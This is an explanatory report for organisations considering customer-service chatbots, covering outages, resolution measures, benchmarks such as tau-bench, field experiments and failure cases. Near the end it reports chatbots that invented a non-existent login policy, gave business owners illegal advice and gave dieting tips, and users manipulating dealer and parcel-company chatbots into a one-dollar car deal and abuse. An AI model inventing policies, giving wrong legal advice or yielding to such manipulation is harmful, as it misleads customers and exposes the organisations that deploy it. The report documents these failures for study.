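Depending on a supplier has its own risks. On 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI, all had outages at about the same time. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, lists the Claude outage as lasting 2 hours and 57 minutes. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), the outage affected Anthropic's API as well as its website, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Some of SpaceXAI's services, which include its American APIs, were disrupted for about three and a half hours after a failure at its computing centre in Memphis.

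OpenAI's status report for that day lists ChatGPT and Codex, but not the API. A support chatbot built on OpenAI's API may therefore have kept working, and one built on Claude might have stayed up by switching to that API. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Walker (2026) points out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail together.

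Outages at a single supplier can last longer. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports raised error rates for 3 hours and 45 minutes on 16 July. A week later, some users of OpenAI's API had errors over nearly seven hours, which OpenAI (2026) attributes to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Two days later, OpenAI disrupted the API again with a faulty configuration update.

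A three-hour outage in office hours would affect around 90 of the example organisation's conversations. That is a nuisance, but the supplier has engineers working on the fault within minutes. If the organisation's own server fails at 6 pm on Friday and its only caretaker returns at 9 am on Monday, the chatbot is down for 63 hours, more than four times the combined length of the September Claude outage and the two longer ones in July. In-house systems can be very reliable, and the one in *Thomson* completed more than 99.9% of requests, but it has a specialist team.

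Price rises are a bigger worry with finished products than with APIs. According to *Thomson*, finished products arguably lower the total cost by removing engineering work, but they can leave customers facing higher prices with no easy way to leave. If Fin raised its price by a fifth, the example organisation would pay $297 more a month at 1,500 outcomes. Moving to another vendor is easier if the organisation keeps its own copies of its documents, written procedures and test questions.

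An organisation that runs a model on its own server doesn't have to worry about a supplier retiring the model. It still has to install security updates, and an update to the software that runs the model can break the chatbot.

The biggest risk to a small in-house system is usually losing the person who looks after it. If the example organisation's IT generalist learned to run the server and then left, the passwords might be on file, but the reasons for each setting probably wouldn't be. The next generalist might not want to run the server. A maintenance contract with a firm that has several engineers reduces this risk but adds to the cost. If one employee must look after the system, a colleague should practise restarting the server from written instructions while that employee is still there to correct mistakes.

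## What counts as resolving a customer's request

Any of these arrangements is worth paying for only if the chatbot solves customers' problems. An organisation can't tell whether it does by counting closed conversations, so it needs other measures.

### One conversation, five measures

Suppose the tenant with no hot water writes to the chatbot on Friday evening. The chatbot replies that an engineer will come within 24 hours, and the tenant leaves the chat. But the chatbot hasn't booked a repair. On Monday the tenant phones, and a support worker books one.

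| Measure | Definition | How this conversation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Share of conversations that end without reaching a support worker, whether or not the problem is solved | Success |
| Resolution rate | Share of conversations in which the customer's problem is solved | Failure, because nobody booked a repair |
| Repeat contact | Share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set period, here seven days | Failure, because the tenant phoned on Monday |
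| Satisfaction | Customers' own ratings, usually from a short survey | One out of five, in a survey the following week |
| Compliance with procedure | Share of conversations that include every step the organisation or the law requires | Failure, because the chatbot gave no job number and didn't mark the repair as urgent |

The timing of the survey matters. On Friday evening the tenant might have given five out of five, because the promise sounded good.

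A customer who gives up also counts as contained, so an organisation can raise its containment rate by making support workers harder to reach. If the tenant had bought an electric heater instead of phoning, the organisation would have recorded no repeat contact either. Fin, the finished product priced earlier, would probably charge $0.99 for the Friday conversation, since the tenant asked for nothing more.

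The most reliable way to measure resolution is to check afterwards whether the problem was solved. Suppose 3,500 of the example organisation's 5,000 monthly conversations end without a support worker, a containment rate of 70%. A worker picks 100 of the 3,500 at random, checks the tenants' records a week later, and finds that the chatbot solved 60 of the problems. That suggests the chatbot solved about 2,100 problems, or 42% of all conversations. With a sample of 100, the true share could be between about 35% and 49%.

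### How tau-bench tests a chatbot

Before a chatbot launches, there are no real customers to follow up, so researchers use simulated ones. The best-known test is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), developed at Sierra, a company that sells customer service chatbots. One language model plays the customer, following a brief that the model under test can't see. The model under test gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the only correct final state and that the replies included any figures the customer needed.

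In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The brief tells the customer to choose whichever saves more money, but to ask about both. The AI agent passes only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and mentions both 54.04 and 41.64. Some of the 50 airline tasks require a refusal. In one, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, and the AI agent has to offer to cancel and rebook instead.

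*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 phone-support tasks in which the customer has to act too, for instance by turning off airplane mode. The simulated customer operates an imaginary phone, and a program checks at the end whether the phone works. Success rates fell by around 20% when models had to guide a customer through the steps instead of controlling everything themselves. A landlord's chatbot would have the same difficulty explaining to a tenant how to restore the pressure in a boiler.

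In both tests the model receives the whole policy at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the model to search for the rules among an invented bank's 698 documents. These total about 195,000 tokens, compared with the 240,000 assumed for the example organisation. The tasks are much more complicated than most questions to a landlord, and require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card require the AI agent to cancel it.

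### Current scores

The phone-support tasks are now too easy to show which good models are better. The best model in the launch paper's headline results solved 49% of them in 2025. By late November 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had scored 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, level with the leader.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) gives results for all three sets of tasks after correcting a scoring flaw. The table shows the percentage of English tasks solved by GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, and by four open-weight models. The number before the B in the Qwen names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

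| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.3 | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

The results are encouraging for in-house models because Qwen3.5-27B did about as well as models that need far more hardware, and it would fit on one consumer graphics card after four-bit compression. Smaller models did noticeably worse.

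Still, it seems unlikely that Qwen3.5-27B is really better than GPT-5.6 Sol at guiding customers through phone repairs. The tasks are public, so developers can train models on them, and Barres and colleagues mention a project that generated training conversations specifically for tau-bench.

Even the best models still fail about half the banking tasks. In March 2026 the top model, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of them. By 1 December the top score in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* had doubled to 51.3%, from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, with Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. Better search alone wouldn't fix these failures. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the right documents, the best of them, Claude 4.5 Opus, still solved only 39.7% of the tasks.

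### Succeeding every time

These scores are averages over single attempts, but a landlord gets the same request again and again. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the chance that one attempt at task $t$ succeeds. If every task has a 90% chance, eight attempts in a row all succeed $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time.

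Real tasks vary in difficulty, which can change the result greatly. All three chatbots below succeed 90% of the time on a single attempt.

| Chance of success on each task | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the shop tasks in 2024, it solved about 61% on one attempt. If the tasks had all been equally difficult for it, it would have had a 2% chance of solving the same task eight times in a row. The actual figure was about 25%, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for it and others very hard.

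A landlord should prefer the last chatbot in the table. If it always fails on one type of request, staff can find that type in testing and send those requests to support workers. They can't do that with a chatbot that fails at random on one request in ten.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly by running each task several times and averaging $(2p_t - 1)^2$ across tasks, where $p_t$ is the fraction of runs in which task $t$ succeeds. The average is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. The first chatbot in the table scores 0.64 and the last scores 1. The paper combines this score with other measures, such as whether a model still succeeds when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Across 15 models released over two years, accuracy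 rose but overall reliability improved only slightly.

### Right outcome, wrong procedure

A chatbot can reach the correct final state in an unacceptable way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agent could pass their test even if it processed a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test published in October, scores the outcome and the procedure separately. It has 20 tasks in each of six regulated fields: banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one banking task, a customer reports an error by phone to a bank that requires written confirmation. US rules require the bank to tell the customer this and give the address to send it to. An AI agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves out the address passes on outcome but fails on procedure.

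Seven models each attempted the 120 tasks once. They reached the right outcome in 69.3% of attempts, but both reached it and followed the required procedure in only 13.8%.

| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
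| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome but only 5.7% also followed the procedure. In healthcare, the models usually got the outcome wrong.

The study tested no Claude or Gemini models and none of the current leading models. It used GPT-6 Astra only as an alternative judge of the conversations. Newer models may well do better, given how quickly scores on the banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* have risen.

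The chatbots did not necessarily break the law in the runs outside the 13.8%, because some of the rules are company workflow. One workflow rule, about reading an insurance policy summary before checking the caller's authority, accounts for failures in 47 runs. A single lapse, however minor, fails the whole procedure. Yu and colleagues wrote the rules from published regulations, and software engineers reviewed them. The customers were simulated.

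The result also depends heavily on an AI judge. In 466 runs the outcome was right but the procedure was wrong, and in 329 of these only the judge found a fault. Yu and colleagues compared the judge with a human expert on 120 conversations. Their figures imply that the judge passed 33 on procedure and the expert 27, so the judge was not too strict overall. But the expert disagreed with 10 of the judge's 33 passes, and Yu and colleagues had used the same conversations to refine the judge.

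The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the gap is too large for strict marking alone to explain. An organisation needs to check procedure and outcome separately. Software can enforce some steps, such as waiting for the customer to confirm.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

Once a chatbot is live, there is no correct final database to compare with, so organisations often use an AI judge to assess whether each conversation went well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this method on 2,160 airline and shop conversations from tau2-bench. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that failed that check.

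Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of these, the AI agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The judge passed all 11, and it still passed 10 when given the full transcript. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six. When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that both people had in the end judged entirely correct.

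A much simpler check, which compares whether a record should have changed with whether one did, caught all 11 without using a language model. It caught only 24 of the 53 conversations with a wrong decision about a change, mostly because it can't detect when an AI agent changes the right record in the wrong way. But it costs little to run, and a support worker can list which requests should lead to a change.

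Yu and colleagues' judge may be more accurate than Im's because it had a checklist for each task, which Im's didn't. Im's agents and main judge were also older models. Even so, an organisation should be wary of a vendor's resolution rate if another language model produced it.

Tests with a database check can also give misleading scores. The original tau-bench scoring treated an empty reply as a technical fault and left the attempt out of the score if the fault persisted. This inflated the scores of models that often failed to reply. Under the old method, Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. Its score fell to 28.7% once Yano and colleagues counted empty replies as failures. A landlord choosing a small in-house model from the uncorrected scores could have picked one that fails most of the time.

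Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid, even though the maintainers had already revised the test. In some, the customer's brief didn't say which payment card to use, so passing was partly luck. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the latest release contains more than 75 task fixes. Test examples can also leak into an AI agent's instructions, which led Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard to withdraw one set of results in December 2025.

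Simulated customers add their own errors. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made mistakes in 40% of shop conversations and critical mistakes in 12%. In the phone-support tasks, the figures were 16% and 6%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls such customers unreliable proxies for real people. A simulated customer following a brief is also less likely to give up than a tired tenant.

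Too little goes wrong in many tests, also. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a set of 703 conversations in which an AI agent scores zero if it skips a step, adds one or takes them in the wrong order. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 0.87 out of 1 when everything worked, 0.51 when a tool failed and 0.31 when the customer left out a necessary detail. Giving it one step at a time raised the last two scores to 0.86 and 0.53. Real tenants often leave out details, so a demonstration with a cooperative customer and working systems is poor evidence of how a chatbot will perform.

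### Building a test from past requests

An organisation can avoid many of these problems by writing its own test. Like the knowledge base test, it starts with randomly chosen past requests, with personal details removed. For each request, an experienced support worker writes down the right outcome, whether a record should change, and which steps the chatbot must take.

| Request | Right outcome | Should a record change? | Required steps |
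|---|---|---|---|
| "No hot water since Friday" | Urgent repair | Yes, one new repair | Ask whether anyone at home is vulnerable; give a job number |
| "Can you take that fine off my account?" | Escalation to a support worker | No | Say when the worker will reply |
| "My boyfriend wants to move in" | Explanation of how to apply for consent | No | Explain that consent must come first |
| "Take my ex off the tenancy" | Refusal, then escalation | No | Promise nothing about the result |

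Support workers can then play the customers, using a copy of the company systems so that no real repair or payment is affected. They should try several wordings, leave out a detail in some conversations, and switch off the repairs system in others. They should also repeat the important requests several times to check whether the chatbot succeeds consistently. The test cases need to stay private, because if the vendor or contractor can tune the chatbot on them, a good score is little evidence that it will resolve real customers' requests.

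A language model can write extra test cases, but someone has to check them. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found recurring faults in generated airline tasks, including invented procedures, missing confirmations and answers marked correct that the policy forbade. They count a policy rule as properly covered only if at least three tasks ask the AI agent to break it, which is a sensible minimum for any rule a landlord cares about.

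The number of cases limits what a good result can prove. If the chatbot's true error rate is $e$, the chance of no errors in $n$ random cases is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last column below assumes that the chatbot answers all 5,000 of the example organisation's monthly conversations.

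| Cases with no errors | Error rate could still be | Bad answers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

If a test of 300 cases found three errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.6%, or 130 bad answers a month. Marking 300 conversations at five minutes each takes a support worker 25 hours, so a test of that size is practical, but marking 3,000 would take more than six weeks of full-time work.

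The formula requires 300 different requests. Running 30 requests ten times each shows how consistent the chatbot is, but shows little about how it handles other requests. The upper limit on the error rate is also higher for each type of request. If rent questions make up a tenth of the sample and the chatbot answers all 30 correctly, its error rate on rent questions could still be as high as about 10%.

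Random sampling will probably miss rare emergencies. If five tenants a month report a gas leak, a sample of 300 conversations contains 0.3 of them on average. The organisation therefore has to write test cases for emergencies, and even if the chatbot handled 50 of these correctly, its error rate could still be 6%. For this reason, the emergency number should appear before every chat, not only when the chatbot is down.

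## What field experiments show about chatbots and support staff

Field experiments can measure how customers react to a chatbot and how much work it takes off support staff, which a test built from past requests can't show. Large companies can run them by giving a chatbot to some of their workers or customers at random and comparing them with the rest. The best-documented experiments are Alibaba's 2024 trials of its drafting tool and its AI agent on Taobao.

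### An AI agent with a human supervisor

Wang and colleagues followed 647 support workers throughout August 2024. For the first two weeks, everyone worked as usual. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI agent on some chats and answered the rest themselves, while the other 345 answered all their chats themselves. Together, the two groups handled 680,676 chats during the month.

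Alibaba judged only 5.8% of these chats standard enough for the AI agent. Of the chats it received, the agent finished about 35% without a worker taking over, or roughly 2% of all chats.

The suitable chats were about 15% shorter in the group with the AI agent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have solved slightly fewer problems. Any such effect was small compared with the 43% of all chats that led to a repeat contact. When unsuitable chats were included, chats were 3% shorter overall, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

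The percentage changes in duration given here differ slightly from the published ones. Wang and colleagues measured changes in the logarithm of duration and treated a coefficient of −0.168 as a 16.8% fall. The exact conversion is $e^{-0.168} - 1$, or −15.5%. The difference between the two methods is much larger for large effects.

### When a worker takes over

The results varied with who started the takeover and why. The table compares each kind of chat with similar chats that workers handled from start to finish.

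| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a request beyond the AI agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software escalated because of frustration | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
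| AI agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers did well when they took over conversations after technical failures. For example, a tenant might ask when the rent is due, and then whether they can pay it in two halves. The chatbot may be unable to answer the second question, but the tenant probably isn't annoyed yet. A worker who takes over at that point needs some time to read the conversation and can then handle it normally.

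Frustrated customers were much harder to win back. The software usually detected their frustration late in the chat, after several useless exchanges. Workers then also put in less effort, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 in the technical cases. They replied more slowly and were less likely to ask questions or offer solutions unprompted, though they showed about as much empathy as usual. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these conversations could not be saved. That is plausible, but one message fewer in ten seems too little to explain a drop of almost a whole point, so most of the damage had surely happened before the worker took over.

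The workers who stepped in unprompted usually did so earlier, when customers were only mildly irritated, and ratings fell by less. This supports early takeover, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table because the experiment randomised which workers had the AI agent, not when they took over. The researchers matched chats on what was known at the start, such as the topic and the tone of the first message. Everyone in the "frustration" row became frustrated, but many customers in the matching chats never did, so part of the 0.93-point gap would probably remain even if the workers had taken over perfectly.

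Early escalation is still a sensible rule because it has little downside. A landlord's chatbot could hand the conversation to staff when a tenant asks the same question twice, instead of waiting until the tenant uses angry words.

The last row shows that customers came back no more often after the AI agent finished a chat alone, but gave far lower ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's style of communication. Only about one in six of these customers and the customers they were matched with left a rating, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but an organisation that tracked only repeat contacts would have missed it. Each of these chats also had a worker assigned to watch it. A landlord that cut posts and left the chatbot unsupervised would lose the unprompted takeovers, which had better results than the other kind of takeover involving unhappy customers.

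### Newer chatbots handle more alone

The AI agent in that trial is more than two years old, and newer chatbots can finish a much larger share of conversations. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tested an in-house model at the company T-Tech that answered questions about referral programmes, which pay customers a bonus for inviting friends. For eight days, customers with such questions went at random to either the new chatbot or an older one that followed fixed scripts, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

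The share of conversations that closed without a worker, known as the containment rate, rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. Repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that customers hadn't simply given up. Reviewers who didn't know which chatbot they were assessing found mistakes in 9.3% of the new chatbot's conversations and 25.9% of the old one's. Satisfaction was slightly lower with the new chatbot, but the difference could be due to chance. In four weeks of monitoring after the launch, the weekly average containment rate ranged from 84% to 88%.

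This is strong evidence that an in-house model can handle most conversations on one well-documented topic, but the topic was very narrow. The chatbot could look up records but not change them. Its knowledge base covered only referral programmes, yet it came to 47,000 tokens, about a fifth of what the example organisation has for all its topics.

The result also depended on training that an organisation without engineers could not do. The researchers started with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that, once compressed, is small enough to run on one good graphics card. They tested it on 500 past conversations that the old chatbot had failed to finish, and used an AI judge to check its written answers for unsupported claims and broken rules.

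| Model | Answers with a fault |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, unmodified | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with automatically improved instructions | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5, unmodified, through an API | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B after training on 4,270 past conversations | 8.6% |

About a quarter of the factual claims in workers' old replies were not fully supported by anything the chatbot could see, so the training rewarded the model for claims that its documents and records supported instead of simply having it imitate those replies. In an earlier live trial, the trained model closed 84.4% of conversations without a worker and GPT-5.5 closed 85.2%. A non-technical organisation could therefore have closed about as many conversations without a worker by using a bought-in model, provided someone built the software around it. Reviewers checked only the in-house versions for serious errors, so the trial can't show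 whether GPT-5.5 was equally safe.

Nubank has also reported large gains. In the card-delivery trial that Gupta and colleagues describe, the share of requests that customers settled without a worker was 29 percentage points higher than with earlier AI versions.

A test at Airbnb was less encouraging. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* compares two designs of the company's in-house support chatbot on live customers. With the new design, replies that escalated outright to a worker fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and softer suggestions of escalation fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. Yet about as many conversations reached workers as before, which may be because customers asked for a worker when the chatbot didn't offer one. The share of customers who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a loss of 2 to a gain of 12.

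### Chatbots that draft replies

Workers using Alibaba's drafting tool stayed in charge of every chat. In January and February 2024, Ni and colleagues compared 2,895 workers who had the tool with 3,045 who didn't. All had been in the job for less than a year, with an average of about four months.

Workers with the tool identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster and finished the whole chat 1.1% faster. Their ratings rose by 0.04 points. These averages include the many chats in which workers ignored the suggestions. The estimated effect of using the suggestions is about four times as large, with chats 4% shorter and ratings 0.18 points higher. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days did not change.

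Ni and colleagues explain this convincingly. The tool helped workers diagnose problems and write replies, but it gave them no new power to solve those problems, because Alibaba's rules on what they could offer stayed the same. Similarly, a tenant who wants a late fee waived may appreciate a quick, friendly refusal but still phone again the next day.

The effect depended heavily on workers' earlier ratings. Access to the tool raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth of workers. Among the highest-rated fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

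Both rating effects are probably exaggerated. The estimated effect for the bottom group includes the entire rise in its average rating during the trial, from 2.18 to 2.98. But workers selected for an unusually bad month tend to improve the next month even without the tool, and those selected for a very good month tend to slip.

There is some separate evidence that the tool disrupted the best workers. When they used it, they spent about 27% longer in other customers' chats before returning, though this estimate is imprecise. They also replied more slowly in the later stages, and the share of customers who contacted support again within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Having a ready-made first reply seems to have encouraged them to start helping another customer while the first one waited.

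*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 workers who supported small businesses that used an American company's software. With a tool that suggested replies, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Managers decided who received the tool first, so this was not a fully randomised experiment, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

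The average gain was larger than at Alibaba, probably because the work was harder. Conversations lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent working out what was wrong, whereas Alibaba's took under eight. The tool was built on GPT-3, which is now old, so a current model might help more.

If the example organisation achieved the same 15% gain, its current work would take 13% fewer hours ($1 - 1/1.15$), equivalent to about one of its eight posts. A worker would still check every reply.

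### Why removing contacts removes less work

A chatbot that answers customers alone usually handles the easy requests, which are also quick to answer, so it may not save much more than one support job.

Suppose 60% of requests are easy and take a support worker 5 minutes each, while the other 40% are hard and take 12.5 minutes. A hundred requests then take

$$60 \times 5 + 40 \times 12.5 = 800 \text{ minutes}$$

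A chatbot that handles every easy request removes 60% of contacts but only 300 of the 800 minutes, or 37.5% of the working time. If a fifth of those customers come back and need 8 minutes each with a worker, they use up $12 \times 8 = 96$ minutes:

$$\frac{300 - 96}{800} = 25.5\%$$

If contacts at the example organisation fell by 60%, the working time saved would support cutting about two of the eight posts, although a manager might expect to cut nearly five. On the earlier assumptions, looking after the chatbot also takes 30 hours a month, which must be subtracted from the 170 hours of conversation it saves.

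The fifth who come back should include only customers who would not have returned after talking to a worker, because the original workload already includes those who would. An organisation therefore needs to know its repeat contact rate before the chatbot starts.

T-Tech's figures show the same effect in practice. The share of conversations that reached a worker fell by 48%, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but workers' time per conversation, averaged over all conversations, fell by only 34%, from 110 seconds to 72. Dividing this time by the share that reached a worker gives about five minutes for each such conversation with the old chatbot and six and a quarter with the new one, an increase of about a quarter.

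The saving can be smaller still. T-Tech also tried a version of its model that had learned to write more like the support workers. The share of conversations reaching a worker fell by about 42%, but workers' time per customer fell by only 11%. Anyone running a pilot should therefore record how many minutes workers spend, as well as how many conversations reach them.

### The workers who remain

In the worked example, the average conversation that reaches a worker grows from 8 minutes to about 11.5. A worker who still handled 30 a day would spend almost six hours in conversation instead of four, so daily targets would have to come down. The easy requests also gave workers a rest between difficult ones. A question about parking permits may be a relief after twenty minutes with a tenant facing eviction.

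More of the customers who still reach staff are likely to be angry, because some have already argued with the chatbot. Alibaba's frustrated customers are an example of this risk. Wang and colleagues suggest that a separate team of supervisors might notice such chats sooner, but they also expect that a team seeing only failed conversations would become exhausted and forget how to do ordinary work. The example organisation's eight workers are too few to split into two teams, so it would be better for them to take turns supervising.

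New support workers normally learn the job on simple requests, and a chatbot that takes all of those leaves nothing suitable for their first month. A drafting tool could make up for some of the lost practice. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, new workers with such a tool resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach. They also seem to have learned from it, because when the tool broke down, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. But those newcomers handled the full range of requests, and none of these experiments tested whether someone can learn the job on hard cases alone.

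An organisation can avoid the problem by deliberately sending some easy requests to newcomers. Ten five-minute requests a day for 20 working days would take only about 17 hours of a worker's time.

Some of the findings are good for staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers were politer to workers who had the drafting tool and asked for a manager less often, and that fewer new workers quit. At Alibaba, workers who supervised the AI agent did better on the chats they still handled themselves. Customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher than the control group's, and the chats were about 2% shorter. The workers also switched away from each chat less often and spent six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent freed workers' attention for the conversations that needed it.

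Pay may have contributed to this improvement. Wang and colleagues report that workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats they handled themselves but were paid only by volume on the chats suitable for the AI agent, so they had a reason to favour their own chats. The gain is also small, as expected when so few chats went to the AI agent.

More importantly, the benefit appeared in an experiment that cut no posts. Workers could give difficult customers more attention because the AI agent had taken over some of their work and Alibaba had not yet given them other work to replace it. If the example organisation cuts two posts as soon as its chatbot saves two posts' worth of work, the remaining six workers will have harder conversations and no extra time for them.

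## How customer-facing chatbots fail

When a chatbot failed in the field experiments, the conversation usually stalled and a support worker took over. Other failures look like successes at first, such as when a chatbot gives a customer a false answer or gives a stranger control of the customer's account. These failures have different causes, and a better language model would prevent only some of them.

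### Invented policies

In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that switching to another computer logged them out. Some wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) that Sam was a chatbot and that no such policy existed. The story spread among programmers, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions.

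The real cause seems to have been a software fault that showed up on slow connections. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes an apology from Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company. Truell said customers could use several machines, the developer who raised the problem had received a refund, and the company now labelled AI-written support emails.

The company had not yet diagnosed the fault, so no document could have explained it. The chatbot should have replied that it had no answer and would pass the question on. A page saying that customers may use several computers would probably have helped, because it would have contradicted the policy the chatbot invented. A better model would be more likely to say that it had no answer, though models are prone to guessing about new faults that no document covers. A support worker who read the draft would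 have had a good chance of stopping it, since staff usually know whether their employer has just changed a policy. Narrower permissions would have made no difference, because the chatbot only wrote an email.

Running the model in-house makes inventions more likely if it means using a small model without extra training, as T-Tech's results suggest.

### Wrong advice about the law

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to* (2026) describes what happened when reporters from The Markup and another newsroom, THE CITY, tested it the following year. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, even though the city had banned this in 2020. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants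 who pay with housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

Kevin Kim, the city official in charge of services for small businesses, had known about the danger. In a recording quoted by The Markup (2024), Kim mentioned the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about refunds and said, "That can't happen to government."

The city kept the chatbot online, improved some answers and added a warning not to treat them as legal advice. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. According to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), New York still uses AI in a city app that matches residents' photos of problems to service requests. A wrong match there is less serious than wrong legal advice, which can lead a shopkeeper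 to break the law.

The correct answers were already in published law, unlike the explanation for Cursor's logouts. A current model with the right documents would very likely get the minimum wage right, but it could still go wrong where the answer depends on a fact the user hasn't mentioned, such as the number of employees. Officials who knew the rules could also have found the errors before launch by checking a few hundred answers. The reporters found them by asking ordinary questions. A warning helps much less, because people ask about the law when they can't judge the answer themselves.

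A landlord's safest approach is to answer tenants' legal questions with a fixed reply approved by a lawyer, and to send anything about eviction to a support worker. Health questions need similar care: an American eating disorder helpline's chatbot gave dieting tips. The risk of harmful advice is much the same whether the model runs on the organisation's own machines or someone else's.

### Users who manipulate the chatbot

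Two early cases are still the best known. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website got the chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar, though the dealer did not sell it at that price. A month later, a frustrated customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was, and DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot. Both chatbots could only write text, so the harm was mostly embarrassment.

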